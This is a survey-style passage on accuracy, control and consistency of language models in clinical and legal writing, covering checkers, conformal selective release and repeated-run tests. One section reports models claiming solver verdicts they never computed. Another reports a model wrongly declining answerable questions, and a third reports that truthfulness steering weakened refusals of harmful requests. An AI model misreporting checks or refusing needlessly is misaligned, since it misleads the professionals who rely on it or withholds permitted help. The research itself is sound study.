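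The plain prompt asked for a friendly summary in simple language. The constrained prompt also asked for an accessible summary, but with five rules: make only claims that the record supports, express uncertainty where the evidence is weak, suggest no diagnosis, keep important qualifications, and neither alarm nor falsely reassure the reader. The third prompt kept these rules and added up to three retrieved everyday-language definitions of medical terms.

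| Model | Measure | Plain | Constrained | Constrained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unsupported claims | 26.4% | 18.6% | 15.2% |
| | Reading level (US school grade) | 7.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| | Medical terms per summary | 16.6 | 26.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Unsupported claims | 19.0% | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| | Reading level | 7.6 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| | Medical terms per summary | 18.4 | 26.3 | 32.4 |
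| Phi-4-mini | Unsupported claims | 27.3% | 21.2% | 22.0% |
| | Reading level | 10.6 | 12.2 | 12.3 |
| | Medical terms per summary | 24.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |

All three models also stated uncertain observations as definite facts less often under the rules. Ayadi and colleagues measure each change with Cohen's d, here the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes across the 500 records. For GPT-4o, the rules raised the reading level (d = 1.39). If the changes follow a bell curve, about nine summaries in ten became harder to read. Adding retrieval raised the level again (d = 0.26), which corresponds to about six in ten. The rise in medical terms was larger, with d = 1.89 for the rules and 2.24 for the rules with retrieval, both compared with the plain prompt.

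Word variety, adjusted for length, fell slightly in GPT-4o's summaries with the rules (d = −0.26) and more with both the rules and retrieval (d = −0.63). It fell similarly in Phi-4-mini's summaries and stayed about the same in Qwen2.5-14B's. Word variety was measured within each summary, so these results do not show whether different patients received more similar explanations.

Part of the added difficulty comes from length. GPT-4o's summaries contained about 19 medical terms per 100 words with the plain prompt and 18 with the rules and retrieval, so the texts must have grown from about 85 words to about 180. The reading formula counts syllables and words per sentence, but doesn't measure whether a text explains its terms. Ayadi and colleagues point out that it can rate "ptosis" (a drooping eyelid) as easier than "congratulations". The retrieved definitions may therefore have helped patients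 more than the scores suggest.

Patients benefit little from accurate text they can't understand. With GPT-4o, the share of supported claims rose from 73.6% under the plain prompt to 84.8% under the rules with retrieval. A patient who understood every claim in the plain-prompt summary would have to understand at least 87% of the summary produced with rules and retrieval to take in the same share of supported claims. A clinician would easily do so, but a patient who struggles with a tenth-grade text might not. However, believing a false claim can do more harm than missing a true one, so a harder text with fewer errors could still be safer.

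The study can't settle the matter because no patients read the summaries and no clinician checked them; software judged which claims the record supported. The prompts also didn't set a reading level, although a program can compute a summary's reading level and reject any summary above a limit. A developer could combine the rules with such a limit before concluding that accurate summaries have to be hard to read.

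### Retrieval for clauses that a contract must contain

In legal drafting, a missing clause can be as serious as a false statement. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) deals with data-sharing agreements, the contracts that set out how organisations may pass on and use each other's data. Ordinary retrieval looks for passages that resemble the request, so it may miss obligations that the request doesn't mention.

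Their method adds the obligations to the search. For a section on transfers to third parties, the ordinary query is "Generate a third-party transfer policy for financial data sharing." The method first adds terms from a formal list of the parts of such agreements, such as "Data Recipient" and "Audit Trail". It then adds obligations from a network of rules extracted from policy documents, such as restrictions on onward sharing, retention periods and procedures for security incidents.

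People labelled the passages as relevant or not. When each search returned six passages, the share that were relevant rose from 52.7% to 56.9%, or from about 3.2 passages to 3.4 on average. The share of known relevant passages that the search found rose from 54.0% to 59.5%. Compared with ordinary retrieval, the search found evidence for more of the required clauses in healthcare, but direct evidence for fewer of them in finance.

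Kumar and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, ordinary retrieval with the same obligations added to the prompt. The simpler method covered 78.7% of the required clauses, compared with 77.8% for theirs and 75.9% for ordinary retrieval alone. Their method scored slightly higher on overall compliance (0.673 against 0.668), which combines five automatic checks, but the difference in their summary score for reliability was not statistically significant. The program that counted clauses differed from manual assessment by 2.6 percentage points on average, about as much as the methods differed from one another.

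The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and each method left out more than a fifth of the required clauses. Once a developer has a list of required clauses, checking the finished agreement against it would probably help more than improving the search, because the check would show the lawyer which clauses are missing. Kumar and colleagues didn't measure diversity, but it has little value here. A lawyer can vary the commercial terms but wants the required clauses in every agreement.

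### When truthfulness weakens refusals

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied two existing methods for making a model more truthful by changing its internal states. Both raised the truthfulness scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the model also complied with more harmful requests.

They then trained a single adjustable direction inside the model, which made its answers more or less truthful. A mild push towards truthfulness changed little, but a strong one raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 12 points and removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests. The cause seems to be that some attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, contribute to both false answers and refusals, so weakening them affects both. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in the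 same way.

The trade-off was largely avoidable. Mahmoud and colleagues identified the internal features linked to refusal and blocked any training update that would change them. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, the model complied with 0.6% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 0.8% before training and 2.9% after standard fine-tuning. Its average score on reasoning tasks was 75.1%, close to the 76.4% from standard fine-tuning. They tested this remedy on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from changing models' internal states, not from the full alignment training that developers use. A hospital that adjusts a model to be more accurate should still retest its refusals.

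A model can also decline too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a factual question-answering test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 56.8% of the questions that had an answer. A low error rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the model declined.

### Does control always cost variety?

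The experiments do not support a general rule that control reduces variety. DoLa reduced it slightly. Chain of Verification often increased it slightly in stories and programs but shortened lists of facts. The effect of retrieval depends on which documents the search returns.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared five ways of choosing papers to show a model before asking it for research ideas. For scientific and cognitive applications, all five made the ideas better but less diverse than showing no papers. The ideas clustered around the supplied papers even when the model reasoned before answering. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that better retrieval often reduces diversity because models stay too close to the retrieved text. But it also describes a system that arranges earlier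 ideas in a graph of connections and scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for plain prompting.

Varied sources can also make answers more accurate. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports that adding documents of different genres improved correctness more than adding copies or paraphrases did. With five documents, the gain over the baseline was 0.24 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.11 for one with 12 billion. The benefit remained when the added documents did not contain the answer word for word. *RAG Collapse* (2026) warns that answers narrow when the retrieved documents are the model's own writing, which could become a problem as more text on the web comes from models. *DIVERGE* proposes a retrieval method to keep answers varied and reports that it balances diversity and quality better than other methods.

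Removing errors inevitably reduces variety when some of the variety consists of errors. In *CREATE* (2026), models build chains of factual links and receive credit for creative ones. The researchers then counted only chains with a minimum share of true links. Creative scores fell steadily as the minimum rose, most steeply between 50% and 70%. Many chains have only two or three links, so a single false link makes a chain 50% or 67% correct, and a minimum of 70% excludes it. The drop was much larger for open models than for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still scored higher when every link had to be true. The more capable models therefore had more variety left without the errors.

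## Experiments on outside checkers and withheld answers

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have separate software check each output against a written rule, such as a limit on reading level. The software then accepts the output, sends it back for correction or withholds it.

### A control loop around the model

Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, built such a system for English reading passages with a set length and reading level. It has five stages:

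1. Generate: the model writes a passage.
2. Evaluate: code averages four standard reading-grade formulas and compares the result with a target band, such as US grades 8 to 10.
3. Adjust: if the passage misses the band, code asks the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both. It keeps the edit only if the edit passes a content check and brings the passage into the band or closer to its centre. The loop stops after five rounds.
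4. Archive: code stores every version with its scores and edits.
5. Analyse: code exports these records, so a developer can trace why the system accepted a passage.

Unlike in Chain of Verification, the model never decides whether its own work is good enough. The same text always gets the same verdict.

With a single prompt, three commercial models reached the band in only 21.1% to 31.6% of cases, over 114 passages. Passages were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the others, by as much as 11 grades. With the loop, the success rate rose to between 92.5% and 98.8% over 240 runs, with fewer than two rounds of editing on average. The tests differed because the single prompts produced new passages while the loop edited existing ones. But two models were used in both, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, rose from 31.6% to 92.5%.

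Zhou and colleagues concede that their result is "close to tautological" as a statement about difficulty. The loop edits a passage until it satisfies the same formula the researchers use to score it. No readers judged whether the passages had become easier.

The content check has limits too. It computes the shares of the source's names, numbers and keywords that survive an edit, and normally requires

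0.45 × names + 0.35 × numbers + 0.20 × keywords ≥ 0.72

Accepted passages averaged 0.92 to 0.93. But the check detects only missing items, so it would pass an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent". Because the score is a weighted average, it can also hide a serious loss. A drug leaflet that kept every name and keyword but lost half its numbers would score 0.45 + 0.175 + 0.20 = 0.825, which is above the threshold, though some edits have to reach 0.85. For dose instructions, a developer should reject any edit that drops a number, whatever its score.

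### Clinical guidelines that run as code

Many clinical guidelines consist largely of if-then rules, which ordinary software can follow. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, divided cancer treatment planning between a model and a program. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts. The program works out the stage of the cancer and follows the guideline's decision tree. The model then writes a treatment plan for the branch the program selected. At least one medical device similarly computes doses outside its language component.

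In one test on lung cancer cases, Lu and colleagues gave a model and the program the same patient facts and the correct stage, then compared the branch each chose with the branch implied by the clinicians' plans. The program matched in 79.9% of cases, and the model with the guideline's rules in its prompt matched in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 58.3%, and adding nine worked examples cut this to 35.4%. For cancers that had spread, the program reached 86.8% and the best prompt 52.1%. The models in the study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would probably follow the rules better.

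A program that follows its rules perfectly will still recommend the wrong treatment if it is given the wrong cancer stage. The program's match rate was 67.0% when the model extracted both the facts and the evidence for the stage, but 24.7% when the program had to work from a free-text description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage. Even when the program computed the stage, the full system got it exactly right in fewer than a third of cases, mostly because the models misread the records.

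### Two layers of checks for a legal question

*PRISM* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) uses constrained decoding to enforce the format as the model writes, then checks rules that need the whole text, such as a rule that every reference must point to something that exists. These later checks use a validator for links between items and a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. If a check fails, the validator or solver identifies the rule and the fields involved, and the model or a human expert repairs that part. PRISM also stores the results, so an auditor can repeat the checks without trusting the model.

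Ma and colleagues first tested PRISM on configuration files for car software. Once the model received retrieved documentation, every file had a valid format, but only 30% passed the second layer. All of them passed when the system put the specific rules in the prompt, although the researchers tested only some of the 1,161 rules they had extracted. In this test, a soft constraint (the rules in the prompt) fixed most of the errors that the hard checks found.

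The legal test used Brussels I bis, the EU regulation that decides which country's courts hear a cross-border civil dispute. The regulation ranks some grounds for jurisdiction above others. For example, Spanish courts have exclusive jurisdiction over a dispute about who owns a house in Spain, even if the defendant lives in France. PRISM's model lists the relevant facts and links them to articles of the regulation. The first layer then makes the model commit to the highest-ranking ground, and the second rejects any answer that breaks the ranking or lacks a required condition. An expert in European civil procedure wrote 30 test cases.

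| Measure | Model alone | With retrieved articles | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 20.0% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Cited provisions that were right | 25.0% | 42.8% | 77.8% |
| Passed all format and rule checks | not reported | not reported | 100% |

PRISM more than doubled the model's accuracy, but 16 of its 30 answers passed every check despite being wrong. One likely cause is that the checks rely on the model's own list of the facts. If the model lists an ownership dispute as a contract dispute, it can apply the contract rules consistently and still name the wrong court.

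The specification can also be wrong, in which case the checker enforces the mistake. PRISM ranks a defendant's appearance in court below an agreement between the parties about where to sue. But under Article 26 of the regulation, a defendant who appears without contesting jurisdiction generally gives the court jurisdiction even if such an agreement names another court.

### How faithfully do models translate rules?

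Writing such rules by hand is slow, so researchers use language models to translate prose into rules. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 translate British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into logical rules, and three clinicians compared each rule with the original. Most of the pancreatic rules were correct, but only about 55% of the lung rules. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent" before a scan. The model rarely invented content, but in one case it replaced an ordinary CT scan with a specialised one that the surrounding text mentioned often. It also failed to express that a scan must come before a procedure to drain the bile duct.

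Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions. About 89% of the recommendations were right, but the rules produced only about 77% of the ones the guideline called for. Most of these errors came from patient facts the model had missed or added, as in Lu and colleagues' study. The logic also treats anything absent from the record as false. One rule, for example, recommends a particular scan for patients with an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. If a doctor forgot to record jaundice, the program would treat the patient as not having it.

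Round-trip translation can reveal errors without an expert. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026), a model translated 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English, and into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. At first, 45% to 67% were, depending on the model and the body of law. Repairing the step that seemed to have failed raised this to between 79% and 95%. The rules that still failed after repair included those with exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, and limits that depend on another fact, such as a speed limit that changes with the type of vehicle.

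A successful round trip is useful evidence but not proof, because both translations can omit the same condition. One of the researchers read 25 of the translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful and one had a small error. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had small errors. Failures therefore often came from a later step rather than the original translation.

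Models can also claim to have run a check that they have not run. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a statement followed from a clause in a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it or was left open. The models translated the clause and the statement into logic, then reported a verdict as if they had run a solver. The researchers ran the solver on the same formulas. Every model sometimes reported a firm verdict where the solver left the question open. The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding formulas that failed to run lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

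Accuracy was higher when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the formulas itself (83.0%) than when the solver did (74.5%), partly because the formulas were often incomplete and the model filled the gaps. But a lawyer who believes the solver produced the model's verdict will trust it for the wrong reason. The developer's code should therefore run the solver and report its result directly.

The most dangerous errors in translating legal statements into code are those that don't crash the program. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model from January 2024 did this translation. When the model invented a function that did not exist, the program failed immediately. Other programs ran and looked plausible but had the wrong meaning, and the researchers noticed these errors only while preparing the paper.

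Newer models make fewer mistakes, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found translation errors in at least 0.5% of the mathematical statements that GPT-6 Astra put into the formal language Lean, and in at least 1.4% of those from Claude Opus 5.5, counting only outputs that Lean accepted as well formed. Audits of two other systems found error rates of about 11% and 30%. Mathematical statements leave much less to interpretation than statutes do, so these rates may not carry over to law.

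Reviewing rules takes experts much less work than reviewing answers. The pancreatic guideline became 40 rules and the lung guideline 56. A clinician can read these once and recheck them whenever the guideline changes, but the patient facts need checking every time.

### A statistical limit on wrong answers

Many useful answers cannot be checked exactly by a program, but a system can still withhold those most likely to be wrong. In selective release, each answer gets a confidence score, and the system shows the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. A method called conformal risk control sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee.

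The developer starts with n answers that experts have labelled right or wrong. Let W(t) be the number of wrong answers among them that threshold t would release, and let α be the highest acceptable chance that a new question leads to a released wrong answer. The developer picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

(W(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 labelled answers and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers, because (24 + 1)/500 = 0.05. If no threshold meets this condition, the system withholds every answer.

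The proof relies on symmetry between the old cases and the new one:

1. Add the new question to the 499 labelled ones, and imagine that we know whether its answer is right. Let t* be the lowest threshold that releases at most 25 wrong answers among all 500.
2. If the new case resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 500. The chance that it is one of those 25 wrong answers is therefore at most 25/500, or 5%.
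3. The developer's threshold releases at most 24 wrong answers among the 499, and the new case can add only one. It therefore also releases at most 25 among the 500, so it is at least as strict as t*, and the 5% limit applies to it too.

The 5% limit covers all questions, including those the system does not answer, so the error rate among the answers users see can be higher. Out of 1,000 questions, the system would on average release at most 50 wrong answers. If it answered only 500 of the questions, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong, and if it answered 200, up to 25% could be.

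The errors can also cluster. If 100 of the 1,000 questions concerned children, all 50 wrong answers could be among them without breaking the guarantee. The 5% is an average over the possible sets of labelled answers, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. A hospital that opened a children's clinic, started using a new drug or updated its model would need to label new cases.

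### When the model keeps changing

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, study specialist models that keep learning after deployment. Their example is a hospital whose contract limits errors to 5% of released answers at every moment, not just on average.

For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps a running score that works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1 and bets that the threshold is safe, meaning that at most 5% of the answers it would release are wrong. With a bet of size 0.5, each right answer above the threshold multiplies the score by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and each wrong one multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. If exactly 5% of the answers are wrong, the average multiplier is

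0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1

so the score does not grow on average. At a higher error rate it tends to shrink. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. A very high score is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe, and the system uses the lowest threshold that has earned one.

Because the method tests 15 thresholds at once, it requires a higher score to approve each one. To keep the chance of approving any unsafe threshold below 5%, a score has to reach about 493. The method adjusts its bet as it goes, but at a constant bet of 0.5, reaching that score would take about 250 right answers in a row, and each wrong answer would cancel the gain from about 26 right ones.

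This test works after every answer and does not require new cases to resemble old ones, so the model can change between rounds. However, an approved threshold must stay safe for some time, and a variant withdraws old approvals at set points in case it does not. Under the theorem, the error rate among released answers is at most the target plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers.

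Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of questions with known answers. The confidence score was the share of five attempts that agreed, adjusted to match past accuracy.

| Test | Wrong if all answers are released | Target | Share released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 21.0% | 20% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
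| CaseHOLD (legal rulings) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |
| TAT-QA (financial reports) | 25.7% | 20% | 49.9% | 8.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% |

The new method's error rate stayed within the target in all 480 runs. Conformal risk control also stayed within the target, but it released no answers on six of the eight tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept retraining small models while the models answered questions in five settings. The new method again stayed within its targets in all 100 runs, and it released at least half of the answers.

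The targets are far looser than the 5% in the hospital example. For each test, Khosravi and Huo chose the strictest target at which any of the older conformal methods released an answer. The target in medicine was 20%, and one in nine of the answers released on the medical exams was wrong. On the legal test, one in five was wrong. Few hospitals or law firms would accept these error rates without further checks.

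The method also did poorly when the researchers reordered questions to imitate sudden changes. It stayed within the limit in all 16 tests but released no answers in 9 of them. Methods that kept releasing answers exceeded the limit in most of the tests. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes the method as "non-refusing" in every setting.

The guarantee also covers only what the verifier measures, which here was agreement with an answer key. If a hospital has a fast, exact check, such as a dose limit, it can block every failure before release and doesn't need a statistical guarantee. Selective release is more useful when the check comes later, such as when a pharmacist reviews the answers at the end of the day.

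### What no verifier settles

A checker can confirm that a treatment follows the guideline but not that it suits the patient. Guidelines often allow several options, and in Lu and colleagues' system the model chooses among them. A frail patient might reasonably prefer a milder treatment to the one most likely to extend life. Some disagreements between the program and the clinicians may have been justified exceptions, but the benchmark counts them all as errors.

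No program can settle whether a legal argument is persuasive, because that depends on the judge, the facts and what the other side argues. Even the meaning of a contract can depend on a choice that can't be settled by logic. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a clause limits the use of confidential information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". The clause forbids every use not named in the agreement only if the agreement names that purpose, and the clause does not say that it does. Two annotators who applied a strict logical standard agreed on 81% of the labels. Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change its verdict, so that a lawyer could decide whether to accept them.

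None of these studies measured how much variety outside checking removes. A checker that rejects only invalid answers leaves all the valid ones available, but some of these designs also exclude valid answers. PRISM selects a single ground of jurisdiction, which suits a neutral ruling, but a lawyer who argues in the alternative also needs the weaker grounds. A confidence score based on agreement has a similar drawback. It works for questions with one right answer, but ten good opening lines for a novel would all differ, and the system would count those differences as a reason to withhold them.

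## Tests that ask the same question many times

A confidence score based on agreement, like the one Khosravi and Huo used, is useful only if a model can give different answers to the same question. Testers can study those differences by sending the same request many times and comparing the answers. Since 2025, researchers have done this with exercise plans, hospital decisions and appeal court cases. The answers often differ, even at a temperature of zero.

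### Why temperature zero does not give identical answers

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical text. But the computer can calculate slightly different probabilities each time, because it rounds after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

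Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows that a common explanation for why a model's answers to the same question vary, that graphics chips do many sums in parallel and add the results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong. The operations that produce a language model's text add their numbers in a fixed order, and repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

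The order of the sums depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A nurse's question may share a batch with three other requests at night and with hundreds at noon. *Vosti* (2026) lists other shortcuts with similar effects, including splitting a long prompt into chunks and reusing stored work from an earlier request.

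These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The more probable token can then change from one run to the next, and the texts diverge from that point. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

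### What identical answers cost

The published remedy is to make the software add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models on servers, adopted the same approach.

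The slowdown can be greater on a shared server, because one request that needs a fixed order forces the whole batch to use the slower method. *LLM-42* (2026) found that the server's total output fell by 56% when only one of the 11 requests in a batch needed identical output. Newer methods cause less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches so that the ordinary fast software always splits the sums the same way, and reports 15% to 324% more output than the original remedy. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its version adds only about 1.8% to the response time.

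A hospital that runs its own open model could therefore get identical answers at a moderate price, while a customer of a commercial service depends on the provider for this. The guarantee covers only the same request on the same hardware and software, so a new chip, an update or one changed word in the question can produce a different answer.

### Similar texts with different instructions

In medicine and law, repeated answers usually need to mean the same thing, but they don't have to use the same words. Nearly identical wording does not guarantee the same meaning, since "10 mg once a week" and "10 mg once a day" differ by a single word.

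Lee (2026), in *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, shows that answers can be very similar without being equivalent. Lee invented six people, four with medical conditions and two healthy, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for an exercise plan 20 times for each. A program then scored how close in meaning each pair of plans for the same person was, with 1 as the closest match. The average score was highest (0.939) for a man recovering from colon cancer surgery and lowest (0.879) for a healthy man who wanted more muscle, perhaps because more kinds of plan are acceptable for him.

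The intensity of the weight training was much less stable. The table shows how many of the 20 plans fell into each category.

| Person | Low | Moderate | High | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with diabetes and obesity | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Woman with high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Healthy man building muscle | 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

Two of the muscle-building plans picked at random have a 44% chance of prescribing different intensities. The similarity score hardly reflects this. Lee points out that the score might not register a change from 50% to 70% of a person's maximum heart rate. The "unclear" plans also failed to follow instructions, because the prompt had asked for weights as a percentage of the heaviest weight the person could lift once.

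The study probably overstates some of the drift. High intensity starts at 70% of that heaviest weight, so plans at 69% and 70% count as different. Another model sorted the plans into categories, and no expert checked its work. Lee also set the temperature to 1.0 to bring out variation. All 120 plans contained the warnings and precautions that the prompt required, so the instructions worked better for including a topic than for fixing a number.

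### Repeated decisions in medicine

Other researchers compare the decisions in the answers instead of the texts. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues asked six models five times about each of four hospital decisions on which guidelines offer little help. One was whether a patient with a recently treated bleeding ulcer should restart a blood thinner before going home. Three models mostly recommended restarting it and three mostly recommended against it, and two of the six gave a different recommendation in two of the five runs. OpenEvidence, a specialised medical model, gave the same recommendation all five times on each decision.

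Newer models also change their answers when a question is repeated. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four models which kidney-protecting drugs were missing for each of 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. They asked each question three times at temperature zero and counted answers as equivalent if they named the same types of drug. All three answers agreed for 89% of patients with Grok 4.1 Fast, 82% with GPT-5.4, 81% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60% with DeepSeek R1.

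Rates like these depend on the number of runs, because a small sample can miss a rare answer, as Cheng and colleagues' calculation showed. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, the chance of missing it is 73% with three runs, 59% with five and 12% with 20. OpenEvidence's perfect score over five runs is therefore weak evidence of stability, and Yeh and colleagues' rates would probably be lower if they had asked 20 times.

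Lowering an already low temperature doesn't always make answers much more consistent. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* used models to predict which students would screen positive for depression. Over ten repeats at temperature 0.1, a GPT model's answers conflicted in 23.6% of 2,258 cases, and a Gemini model's in 1.5%. In a smaller sample with five repeats, the GPT model's answers conflicted in 16.5% of cases at temperature 0.1 and 15.5% at zero. The two models' most common answers were about equally accurate, with scores of 0.734 and 0.739, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference in stability.

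*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested a series of OpenAI models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found that some newer models were less consistent than an older one.

| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 cases | 5 cases | 22 cases |
| o4-mini-high | 21 cases | 20 cases | 4 cases |

A tester who looked only at consistency would choose the older model, which gave wrong advice every time in almost half of the cases.

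### Scoring the worst of several answers

One way to combine consistency and quality is to ask how bad the worst answer is likely to be. OpenAI's HealthBench includes a stress test of this kind, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, used the same measure on a new set of clinical questions. A grader scores n answers to the same question, and the "worst at k" score is the lowest score one can expect among k of them picked at random. If s₁ is the lowest of the n scores and sₙ the highest,

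worst at k = Σᵢ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An answer is the worst of the k if the other k − 1 all come from the answers ranked above it.

Suppose nine of ten answers score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The average is 0.82, which looks good. If three patients each get a different one of these answers, there is a 3 in 10 chance that one of them gets the bad answer, so the worst-at-3 score is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. With ten patients, one is certain to get it, so the worst-at-10 score is 0.1.

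Wang, Tang and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 60 questions from six models from mid-2025. DeepSeek R1 scored about 0.6 to 0.8 when k was 3 or less, but only about 0.4 when k was 10. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 fell by two-thirds. MedGPT, a medical model, scored highest at every k, though its score fell by about a third.

The results should be read with caution because MedGPT's maker, Medlinker, employs several of the researchers, and because DeepSeek R1 graded the answers, including its own. The score takes the lowest of ten grades, so a single mistakenly low grade can pull it down.

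Unlike the similarity scores, the measure penalises variation only when some of the answers are bad, so ten good explanations of a weekly dose would score well even if they all differed.

### Legal questions that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models reach the same legal conclusion each time. They used 500 US federal appeals court cases decided two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names to make the cases harder for the tested models to recognise. They then asked each of three models 20 times, at temperature zero, which side should win each case.

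| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

In a test on 50 of the questions, o1 itself gave conflicting answers to 14 (28%). The model always ran at temperature 1.0, so some variation was to be expected.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the model had weighed the same arguments differently. In one free speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and different runs reached different views on that point. Only 24 questions produced conflicting answers from each of the three models, so most of the instability was specific to individual models, although 24 is about twice as many as chance would predict.

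These rates apply to unusually hard questions. Every case had already divided the judges, and o1 had instructions to present the two sides with equal strength. The task also required a verdict on the whole dispute, while lawyers often ask narrower questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models interpret legal language, notes that the task therefore reveals little about how stable models are on the meaning of a single term. No one seems to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026, but Yeh and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 in medicine suggest that the problem persists.

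### The same question in other words

Two nurses rarely word a question the same way, so repeating one prompt tests only part of a model's consistency. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) separates repeatability, which is agreement under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under different conditions chosen in advance. These definitions follow a draft guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration. In the study, the different conditions were five prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses first or updating probabilities as evidence came in.

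The study collected 912,000 answers by running each combination of three models, five prompts and 608 cases 100 times. The cases were 518 medical exam questions and 90 real patients with rare, hard-to-diagnose conditions. The choice of prompt affected the scores less for the real patients than for the exam questions. Under four of the five prompts, GPT-4's right diagnoses on the exam questions were no more repeatable than its wrong ones, and reproducibility was also unrelated to accuracy.

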